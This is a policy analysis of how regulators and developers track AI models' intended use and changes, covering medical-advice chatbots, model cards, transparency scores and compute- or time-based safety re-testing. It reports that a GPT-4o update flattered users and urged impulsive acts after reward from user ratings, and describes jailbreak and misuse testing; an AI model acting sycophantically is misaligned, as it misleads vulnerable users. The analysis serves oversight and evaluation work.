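Neither answer works for every case, and a sensible rule would probably make each party responsible for what it controls. The provider would answer for what the agent does with ordinary instructions and default settings, and the customer for the data and permissions it adds. A customer that turned off a warning about job applications, for instance, could hardly blame the provider. The Act does not currently divide responsibility this way, and CERRE wants the Commission's AI Office to address the question.

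### Language models that give device-like advice

Doctors and the public already use general-purpose systems for medical purposes that the systems' makers say are not intended. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that most language models come with a warning against using them for clinical decisions, but that the public increasingly relies on them for decisions about health.

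*Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output*, published in March 2025 by Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter, studied whether instructions could keep a model from acting like a medical device. Weissman, a medical researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, explained the study's design in an interview for Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*.

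The researchers tested two models, GPT-4 and Llama-3. They wrote prompts in which a clinician describes a patient, asks for advice, and asks again as the patient's condition changes. They based their criteria on the FDA's guidance about which decision-support software counts as a device. That guidance assumes that a clinician in a time-critical emergency cannot properly review a recommendation, so software that gives specific advice in an emergency is likely to be a device. The researchers also gave the models one or several examples of answers that would keep them from counting as devices.

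A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers ran every combination of inputs five times and recorded the share of answers that met the criteria. The answers varied, and both models gave advice that would qualify them as devices across a broad range of clinical settings, despite the examples, most often in emergencies. When the prompt described a probable cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. But both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which requires a trained clinician.

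This is good evidence that a few examples in a prompt did not reliably confine these models to a permitted role, but weaker evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice. The researchers invented the cases, and with five runs, the share for any one combination can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. Both models are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The study also did not test whether the advice helped or harmed patients.

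The output also has limited legal significance, because output alone does not make a product a medical device in the United States. The FDA would also need evidence that the maker intends the product for a medical use. Penn LDI notes that the models would probably meet the criteria for regulation if companies marketed them for clinical decisions.

Weissman suggests that companies could constrain their models more tightly, as they already try to do to prevent the release of dangerous information. Alternatively, the FDA could authorise software for "generalized" decision support, not tied to a specific disease. He finds this exciting and probably easier than holding a model to a single use, but doubts that anyone yet knows how to ensure safety and effectiveness across such a broad range. He also proposes different rules for clinicians and bystanders. Much of the emergency advice in the study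 matched what a bystander should do, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, and a rule that made every chatbot refuse medical questions would deprive bystanders of that advice.

### How the FDA treats general chatbots

The FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots, even when people use them for health, according to MedTech Dive. When MedTech Dive asked in 2026, the agency had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. Many companies keep to administrative tools and other functions that don't require review. For example, the glucose-sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users personalised wellness recommendations, and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA first.

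A chatbot's maker may be subject to regulation even if it disclaims medical use. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their health records and helps them understand test results. OpenAI says the product is not for diagnosis or symptom screening. *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, argues that such a statement is not enough to avoid regulation. This fits the FDA's definition of intended use, which treats a product's design as evidence of its purpose. A feature that explains a person's own blood test is at least close to medical advice, even with a disclaimer.

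Under the Commission's draft, if a provider markets an assistant for every use and excludes none, its intended purpose includes high-risk uses. In the United States, by contrast, the FDA would need evidence that the company intended a medical use, and it would have less evidence if the company said nothing about health. The FDA has said it won't infer a new use solely from a firm's knowledge of how health care providers use its device, but that applies to devices the agency has already authorised, so it may not help a chatbot company.

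The law exempts some software for health professionals from device regulation. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. According to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, the agency relaxed its reading of one of the four criteria but kept its policies on software that advises patients or caregivers. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental move towards deregulation. The exemption therefore offers little to developers of chatbots that give medical advice directly to the public.

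The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI doesn't settle how to classify general chatbots. It suggests rating a function by what it does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong answer. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that a company must first know whether its function is a device, and the FDA doesn't explain which functions are. It doesn't explain which agents are devices either, though some may be and others not. The FDA's accompanying page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, adds that the paper is not meant to address whether these approaches would need new legal powers.

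The paper offers one idea for reviewing a system with too many possible uses to test individually. The FDA would assess the system's competence roughly as examiners assess a doctor's, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings. This could provide the baseline that general-purpose systems lack, because a company could put each new version through the same tests. It would be less useful for noticing a new purpose, because a chatbot may start answering questions in a field that no examiner thought to include. A doctor who began to do a different kind of work would be limited by her licence, and her colleagues would object.

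The agency received hundreds of comments on the paper (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The policy director of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted to go further, with more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. That would mean regulating chatbots by how people use them, and the FDA would need some other way to decide which of their many uses to review.

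## Model cards and system cards as records of intended use

Most general-purpose models have no assessed purpose, so anyone who wants a baseline usually has to rely on the developer's own documents. A model card describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results, and a system card also covers the safeguards and the product around the model. Developers began publishing these cards voluntarily, though some laws now require parts of them. If two versions of a model each have a card, an outsider can compare the cards to judge whether the newer version is still meant for the same job.

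### What the model card paper asked for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with every trained model they release. Organisations were using such models in hiring, medicine and policing, but the documentation included little about what a model was for or where it failed. Systematic errors, such as face recognition that worked badly for darker-skinned women, were found only after the software was in use.

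The section of the card on intended use has three parts:

- Primary intended uses: the tasks the developer had in mind, described as broadly or narrowly as the developer chooses.
- Primary intended users: for example, hobbyists or businesses.
- Out-of-scope uses: things people might try to do with the model but shouldn't, such as running it on very short texts. Mitchell and colleagues took this idea from warning labels on food and toys.

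The card should also explain how the model differs from earlier versions, so that readers can compare them and match known bugs to the right version.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report test results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations of groups such as older women, because an average can hide a decline in one group. In a made-up example, a developer tests a smile detector on photographs of 900 younger and 100 older adults. The first version classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly. The second classifies 855 of the younger adults and 75 of the older ones correctly, so overall accuracy rises from 90 to 93 per cent while accuracy for older adults falls from 90 to 75 per cent. A company that had bought the software for a care home would need to know about the lower accuracy for older adults.

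The format has a weakness as a baseline for later versions, because the developer decides how broadly to state the purpose. If a card gives the purpose as "labelling images", hardly any later version will depart from it. Many developers are also vague. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of about 32,000 model cards, found that what the model was designed to do was the most common theme in the sections on uses, but it appeared in only 58.2 per cent of the sections that developers had filled in.

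### Intended use in cards from Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind (2026) published a card in July for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots understand their surroundings. Under "Benefit and Intended Usage", the company lists abilities rather than purposes: visual, spatial and temporal understanding, tool use, and detecting whether a robot has completed a task. A robot that sorts parcels and one that lifts hospital patients both need all of these abilities, but a reviewer would treat the two uses very differently.

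Google DeepMind describes the model's known limitations by referring readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model, and also uses that card as the starting point for acceptable use. This avoids repetition, but a weakness that is only a nuisance in a chat, such as misjudging a distance in a picture, could cause a robot to injure someone.

Google describes its general models in much the same way. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* gives the intended use as problems that require creativity, strategic planning and step-by-step improvement. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google aimed to give more information about intended uses than in earlier cards. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, it relied on the Gemini 3 Pro card for acceptable use, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. When a developer reuses the previous version's text like this, the documents will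 show no change in permitted use, regardless of what the new version can do.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) opens by placing the model in its series, then turns to training data and safety tests. OpenAI described the model's uses instead in its *Model Release Notes*, where that day's entry presents GPT-5.4 as a model for coding and for professional work with spreadsheets, presentations and documents. The release notes come much closer to the "primary intended uses" that Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to state. They could also serve as evidence of intended purpose under the EU AI Act.

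### Full cards and addenda

In November 2025, OpenAI documented a modest update in an addendum, a short supplement to an existing card. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives new safety scores and refers readers to the GPT-5 card for most of the safeguards, which were largely the same.

The addendum shows how much a model's apparent progress can depend on the choice of baseline. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant after its release, so it compared GPT-5.1 Instant with the versions from August and October 2025. The new model did better than the August version on every test in the main set. But it did slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot). The August comparison alone would not have shown these declines.

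OpenAI published a full card for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. It compares the model mainly with GPT-5.2 Thinking, because OpenAI never released a GPT-5.3 Thinking. The older models' scores come from their latest versions, so they may differ from the scores OpenAI published at launch. This is a fair way to show users what will change when they switch, but without a comparison with the original version as well, it can miss a slow decline.

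The tests change too. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, with a harder one. It also ran the new test on two earlier models, so readers can still compare the three. But it plans to leave two other tests out of future cards until it has fixed problems with their grading. Google warned in the Deep Think card that the results were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Even a reader with every card in a series might therefore struggle to follow one measure for more than a few versions.

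Detailed comparisons can reveal a change that an overall score doesn't show. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, GPT-5.4 scored 62.6 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 63.3. Yet OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked users for much less context. It was more precise when it had enough information, but worse at asking for more when something might be missing. A person who mentions a headache but not the medicines she takes could get a different kind of help from the new version.

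### New uses and new tests

OpenAI tied one of its tests to a particular use, in which GPT-5.4 operates a computer for someone. The model should ask for confirmation before risky actions, and OpenAI now lets outside developers adjust when it asks. OpenAI improved its test for this behaviour and ran the new version on both GPT-5.4 and earlier models. The GPT-5.1 addendum reports tests for mental health and emotional reliance, which OpenAI had recently added to its standard checks. OpenAI chose to add these tests and does not say that a change of use automatically requires them.

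OpenAI came closer to a general rule in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how it reviews new models. The company has people try to break the safeguards of frontier models and of models "introducing risky new product surfaces". A product surface is a way of reaching the model, such as a voice app or a browser the model controls. A new surface would often bring new uses, but people can also start using the same chat window for something new.

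A check that OpenAI piloted for GPT-5.4 can also miss new uses. The company took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 99.9534 per cent of the new model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy even without other safeguards, so about one in 2,100 would not. This method works well for testing how a new model handles existing uses. But if GPT-5.4 is so much better with spreadsheets that accountants start giving it whole ledgers, the sample will include few such conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that usage drifts over time.

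According to ConductAtlas, Google ran more cybersecurity tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro because the previous model had reached an alert threshold. The decision to test more therefore depended on capability rather than use.

### Releases with a late card or none

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable available). OpenAI had published safety reports for its earlier fine-tuned models, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. A spokesperson referred CyberScoop to the company's safety framework, which focuses on severe harms. OpenAI later added that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with it.

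That later argument is that the earlier review should largely cover the new model if people will use it as they used the old one. But GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on a software engineering benchmark, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. A gain of that size can lead programmers to hand over work they used to do themselves, even if the interface stays the same.

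SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, looked at what happens when a customer replaces GPT-4o with GPT-4.1. It set up a financial advice chatbot with 11 security rules, then ran more than 1,000 simulated cases with the same instructions for both models. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

SplxAI wrote those instructions for the older model, so the comparison does not show that GPT-4.1 is three times as dangerous when set up well. The testers got better results after spending four to five hours writing new instructions based on OpenAI's advice. Many businesses would probably keep their old instructions, and they could have learned of the risk from a card that included this kind of comparison.

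Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had a narrower complaint, that OpenAI wasn't clear enough about having backed away from a commitment. He accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, and thought it better to drop a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. His complaint seems the most persuasive criticism, because customers who expect a card can't easily tell whether a missing one means the developer found nothing worth reporting or didn't look.

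In two other cases, the card arrived late. In one, OpenAI launched Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports, in February 2025, some weeks before it published a card. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models confirms that the product uses OpenAI's o3 model and describes how OpenAI releases such models in stages, from early testers to paying subscribers and then free users. The delay mattered because subscribers were already relying on the reports, and an unattended search through many web pages is a different use from answering a question in a chat. A company could still argue that the card matters most once the product reaches the wider public.

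Google released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. It promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 models were generally available, and a separate report on dangerous capabilities soon. By 9 May it had updated the card, and it explained that it might revise cards as models improved.

Google's approach has some logic, since full documentation of a model that is still changing soon goes out of date. The label "experimental" is also a warning to users. However, it describes the developer's plans rather than how people use the model, and someone who pastes a contract into an experimental model faces the same consequences if it misreads a clause. A short card at the first public release, with a fuller one later, would address most of the objection with little extra work.

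### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An ordinary update to ChatGPT had a more visible effect on users than any of these releases. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, which reached all users by the next day. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, a process that took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

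OpenAI traced the problem to post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

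The weight given to user ratings can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer gets 8 points from the main signal and 4 from user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If user ratings count for 20 per cent of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If they count for 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4, even though the scores from each signal are the same.

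Before release, OpenAI tested the update on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, checked its safety, and gave it to a small number of users to compare with the existing version. The results generally looked good, and the users liked it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some felt its behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and its release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

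According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. The harm seems to have come from combining several apparent improvements in one release, unlike bio-creep, which builds up over many.

A system card probably wouldn't have helped much. OpenAI could have published good scores that gave readers no reason to worry. The most useful information was the unease of a few testers, which companies rarely publish. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had explained too little about the changes in its release notes.

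The company promised several changes to its launch process:

- It would treat problems with behaviour, such as deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only a tester's judgement.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI concluded that no launch is "small". *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, called OpenAI's first account of the sycophancy incident "paper thin". Willison (2025) also criticised that account but was delighted with the longer explanation that followed.

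The GPT-5.1 addendum provides some evidence about the first promise. Seven months after the incident, OpenAI reported that both new models did slightly worse than their predecessors on its offline test for emotional reliance, and it released them anyway. It had reasons to do so, since GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant, and early measurements with real users favoured GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI did not state how large a decline would have stopped the release. The new tests gave readers information they would not have had in April 2025, but the addendum doesn't show how much weight the results carried in the release decision.

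The April update also shows the limits of reviewing a model against its purpose. OpenAI's stated goal was for ChatGPT to help people explore ideas, make decisions or envision possibilities, and a flattering chatbot still seems to fit that description. A reviewer who asked only whether the purpose had changed would have answered no. But OpenAI had noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A chatbot that agrees with everything can badly hurt someone deciding whether to leave a marriage, even if someone fixing a spreadsheet may hardly notice.

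### What the transparency index found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) shows how well companies across the industry document uses and changes. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, and OpenAI's fell by 14 points, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of the fall may come from a harder test, because 55 of the questions were new and the researchers made others stricter.

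| What companies disclose | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Permitted, restricted and prohibited uses | All 13 companies |
| A change log | All 13 companies |
| How they label, update and retire versions | 7 of 13 companies |
| Risk tests done before release and reported at release | 4 of 13 companies |
| Usage data | Average score of 25 per cent |

The perfect scores in the first two rows are less impressive than they look. A list of permitted uses covers what the company will allow, which is often far broader than what it designed or tested the model for. A company can earn the change-log point with just a version-by-version record of new features, fixes or improvements. OpenAI earned that point for o3, although it had admitted that its release notes for the GPT-4o update were inadequate.

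The third row matters more to businesses that build on these models. Stanford CRFM explains that OpenAI offers two kinds of model name. One always points to the latest version, and the other includes a date and points to a version that stays the same until OpenAI retires it. If a recruitment vendor uses the first kind, its product may start ranking applicants differently even though its staff have changed nothing. Using the dated name would let the vendor test a new version before switching. Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI had not published such a system, so their customers may struggle to tell which version they are using.

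Companies score low on usage data, and this is the most serious gap for judging whether a model's purpose has changed. Wan and colleagues found that no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. They consider Anthropic a leader here because it has published findings from one million consumer conversations. Some companies that sell mainly to businesses say they don't have this information because their customers don't share it.

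The index also scores companies on whether they publish an anonymous, representative breakdown of what people use their models for, and OpenAI scored zero. If developers published the same breakdown before and after each major update, outsiders could see whether more people had begun asking for, say, medical or personal advice. They could not be sure the update was responsible, since habits change anyway, but a sharp rise would give the developer a reason to test the model for that use.

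## Re-evaluation triggered by training compute or elapsed time

A developer needs a rule for when to retest a model, because the model keeps changing during training and often after release. In 2023, AI companies began to publish frontier safety frameworks, their policies on testing for severe risks. Under the first frameworks, a company would repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities when a model's effective compute had grown by a set multiple or when a set number of months had passed. Neither trigger depends on the model's stated purpose, so a developer could not avoid a test by leaving the model's description unchanged.

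### The first rules

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It expected that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. If a model reached a warning level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

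Under its initial *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, OpenAI would test as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change". This included testing whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, called this great and pointed out that Anthropic had committed to test only after two doublings.

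Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, set a goal of re-evaluating models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company planned to have the framework in place by early 2025.

### What effective compute measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Developers also find better methods, which get a better model out of the same number of operations. Effective compute combines the two:

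effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference model

To estimate efficiency, a developer can train a series of models with the old method and plot how their errors fall as compute grows. Suppose the reference model took 100 units of compute, and a new model takes 125 but predicts text as well as the old method would with 500. The new method is four times as efficient (500 ÷ 125) and the developer used 1.25 times as much compute, so effective compute has risen fivefold. That is enough to trigger a new test under OpenAI's rule or Anthropic's, but not under Google DeepMind's.

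To check that result, an outsider would need to know the training compute, the reference model and the curve for the old method. Developers of leading models usually keep all three secret.

The companies also define effective compute differently. In 2023, Anthropic gave a model's error in predicting unseen text as an example of how to track it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes a plan to use a weighted mix of datasets on subjects such as coding and science, but calls the method an open research question and says the company might switch to another metric. Google DeepMind used scaling laws, which are formulas for how performance improves with size, to combine model size, the amount of data, algorithmic progress and compute. It estimated that a sixfold rise in effective compute would mean a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large.

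Choices like these can determine whether a company has to test. For example, a model's effective compute might have risen sixfold when measured on coding and threefold when measured on science. A company could in good faith weight the two equally or give science three quarters of the weight. With equal weights, the average increase is 4.5-fold, and Anthropic's fourfold rule applies. With the heavier weight on science, the average is 3.75-fold, which is below the threshold.

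Outsiders can measure something related from public test scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The method needs no information about training compute, so anyone with the scores can repeat it.

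A single number can miss changes that should trigger safety tests, though. Several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A model could likewise become much better at one dangerous task while its overall score hardly moved.

### How long each step takes

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been rising about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company that keeps its training compute constant still increases its effective compute about sixfold a year. When effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a k-fold increase takes 12 × log k ÷ log g months. At sixfold growth, a doubling takes 12 × log 2 ÷ log 6, or about 4.6 months. If the company also doubles its training compute every year, g is 12 and a doubling takes about 3.3 months.

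| Growth in effective compute per year | Months to twofold | Months to fourfold | Months to sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (image recognition, 2012–2019, better methods only) | 16 | 32 | 41 |
| 6 times (better methods, constant training compute) | 4.6 | 9.3 | 12.0 |
| 12 times (better methods, training compute doubles) | 3.3 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| 35 times (Anthropic's estimate for 2018–2024, including post-training) | 2.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 |

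The first row comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that matching a well-known image classifier took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For the last row, Anthropic multiplied three yearly rates: 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for better algorithms and an informal 3 for post-training, which covers improvements made after the first large training run. These rates come from different kinds of model and different methods, so the table gives only a rough idea of how much the intervals have shortened.

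With steady growth, the three-month rule would nearly always have triggered a re-evaluation before the compute rule, because effective compute would have to grow 256-fold in a year to rise fourfold in three months. The compute rule mattered more for sudden jumps. If a company trains its next model with ten times the effective compute of the last one, a fourfold rule requires a test partway through the run, when the company can still stop. A rule that applied only to finished models would allow the whole tenfold jump before any test.

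### The safety buffer

A model tested at intervals could become dangerous between two tests. In 2023, Anthropic addressed this risk by aiming for a sixfold buffer. It designed its warning tests so that a model would fail them at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the company expected real danger.

Suppose the danger begins at 600 units of effective compute, so the warning test should go off at 100. In the worst case, the company tests a model at 99 units and sees no warning. The next test comes at four times as much compute, 396 units, and gives a clear warning while the model is still well short of 600. Because the sixfold buffer is larger than the fourfold step between tests, training can continue while staff finish their evaluation. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, they have about two months before it reaches 600.

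Google DeepMind set both the step and the minimum buffer at sixfold, which left a much smaller margin. With the same figures, the second test would come at 594 units, when the model was almost at the danger level. The company could avoid this by designing tests to trigger earlier than the framework required.

The buffer also depends on how an ability will grow with compute, which nobody knows. To place a warning test at a sixth of the dangerous level, a company has to predict that growth before any model has the ability. A model that fails a laboratory task might succeed with twice the compute, or only with fifty times as much.

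### Post-training, tools and time to think

Developers can make a model much more capable without repeating the expensive first stage of training. They can fine-tune it on examples of a task, let it run code or search the web, or give it more computation at answer time to reason at length or try several solutions. A measure based on how well the model predicts text will miss much of this improvement.

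The cost of such changes is a poor guide to their effect. When Anthropic defined the next danger level for its models in 2023, it included anything a model could do after extra work costing less than 1 per cent of its training. An extra 1 per cent of compute would barely count towards the fourfold increase that triggers a re-evaluation, even if it gave the model a dangerous new skill.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind used calendar time to cover this gap. In 2024, Anthropic said it did this because it had no metric for estimating the effect of these improvements more precisely. It guessed informally that post-training added the equivalent of a threefold rise in effective compute each year. At that rate, three months of progress equals a 1.3-fold rise and six months a 1.7-fold rise. Both are well below fourfold, so if the guess is right, the calendar rule was stricter than the fourfold compute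 rule.

The guess covers the years up to early 2024, before OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The scores from Ho and colleagues suggest that such training can bring a larger gain. The best available models improved by about 0.55 points a year on their scale.

| OpenAI model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
| o1-mini, high effort | 2.16 |
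| o1, high effort | 2.28 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 2.29 |

The gap of 0.51 points between GPT-4o and o1 equals about 11 months of progress at the usual rate, although OpenAI released both in 2024. Two of the small reasoning models also scored higher than GPT-4.5, a much larger model that does not reason at length before it answers. These comparisons are indirect evidence, because the models may differ in other ways and the scores don't separate the effect of training from the effect of extra computation at answer time. The combined gain is what matters to a safety tester, since an attacker could use both.

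A model can also improve substantially through updates that keep the same name. Ho and colleagues scored the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and the October version at 1.97. That gain equals about three and a half months of progress at the usual rate, and it came in roughly four months. A customer who tracked only the model's name would have missed nearly all of it.

### Anthropic's longer interval

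In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its three-month interval with a six-month one and kept the fourfold rule. A quick preliminary check would now determine whether a model needed a full assessment. It did if it was "notably more capable" than the last model fully assessed, meaning either a fourfold rise in effective compute on automated tests in risky subjects, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The executive in charge of the policy could also order a full assessment at any time. The company aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a model meeting either condition.

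Anthropic compared each new model with the last one it had fully assessed. This guards against small updates accumulating, as they can in medical devices, where they gradually degrade performance. If each version raises effective compute by 20 per cent over the one before, no single update comes close to the fourfold threshold, but eight updates raise it 4.3-fold over the last assessed model.

Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. This is a fair point, because repeating a weak test does not fix its weaknesses. But the longer interval lets more change build up between tests, so the case for it depends on the company using the extra time to improve the tests.

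The company also dropped the sixfold buffer, saying the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be. Instead, Anthropic would have to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. It would also informally forecast how much the results might improve with further training and better techniques before the next round. If a model was just below a threshold, the executive in charge could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step.

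Dropping a number that nobody could justify was reasonable. But the buffer had given outsiders a specific promise to hold the company to, and they will find it much harder to dispute the company's judgment of what counts as "far enough".

### A late evaluation and missing techniques

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) disclosed where the company had fallen short of its previous policy. Anthropic had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It had also been unclear about how and where to record changes to some placeholder tests that it had listed in 2023 and later replaced.

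The more serious disclosure was about elicitation, testers' efforts to bring out the most a model can do. In some evaluations, Anthropic had not used standard techniques that might have produced slightly better results. These included chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-N, in which testers collect several answers and keep the best.

Leaving out best-of-N can lower a score substantially. Suppose a model solves a task on 20 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent and the tester can recognise a correct solution, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. A real attacker can often try ten times, so a test that allows one attempt may badly understate the risk.

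Anthropic judged that each of these lapses had posed minimal risk at most. It had used the three extra days to refine its evaluations, it considered the replacement tests more accurate than the placeholders, and its results still showed that the models were far enough from the thresholds. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it had to track its own compliance better.

Some critics doubted that the risk of badly underestimating a model could be low when testers had left out such basic elicitation techniques, though they agreed that better elicitation probably wouldn't have pushed those models over a threshold. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy accepted in a public discussion that the underestimate had been significant, but argued that the models were too far from the thresholds for it to matter. That argument becomes weaker as models approach a threshold,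 because a missing technique could then more easily change the decision.

Critics also argued about the new interval. The policy said that Anthropic would "routinely" run the preliminary check, without saying how often, so a full assessment might start more than six months after the last one. But the old rule had implied a deadline for finishing the tests, which is awkward when nobody knows how long they will take. One critic found six months acceptable for the time being, but thought that developers should test the final version of a model before release once models came closer to being dangerous. The same critic warned that companies would have a reason to rush a test that holds up a release.

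Others objected that the policy had become vaguer overall, replacing specific measures with general aims, and they wanted outside auditors to make up for the lost detail. Anthropic planned to commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its own procedures. Reviewers would therefore catch a late evaluation more easily than a weak one.

### Developers that still use numbers

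Few developers now publish a numerical trigger based on compute or time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. Nine of them cover the timing or frequency of evaluations. Most of the passages METR quotes tie testing to a stage of development or to a judgement about the model.

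The South Korean internet company Naver had the rule closest to the early ones. It aimed to test its systems every quarter for the risk of losing control of them, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold, with computing power as one possible indicator of the increase. Microsoft would run a first check at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools, and then run deeper tests if a model showed frontier capabilities. Anthropic still had its fourfold and six-month rules at that point.

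The passages on timing that METR quotes from OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no such numbers. OpenAI had moved to testing any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold. Google DeepMind assessed a later version of a model if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. The start-up Magic did set a number, a score of 50 per cent on a coding benchmark, at which it would have to adopt a full set of dangerous-capability tests.

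Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold rule as well. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. This schedule is the only part of the original timing rule that still includes a number. Between reports, the company analyses a model separately if it judges the model significantly more capable.

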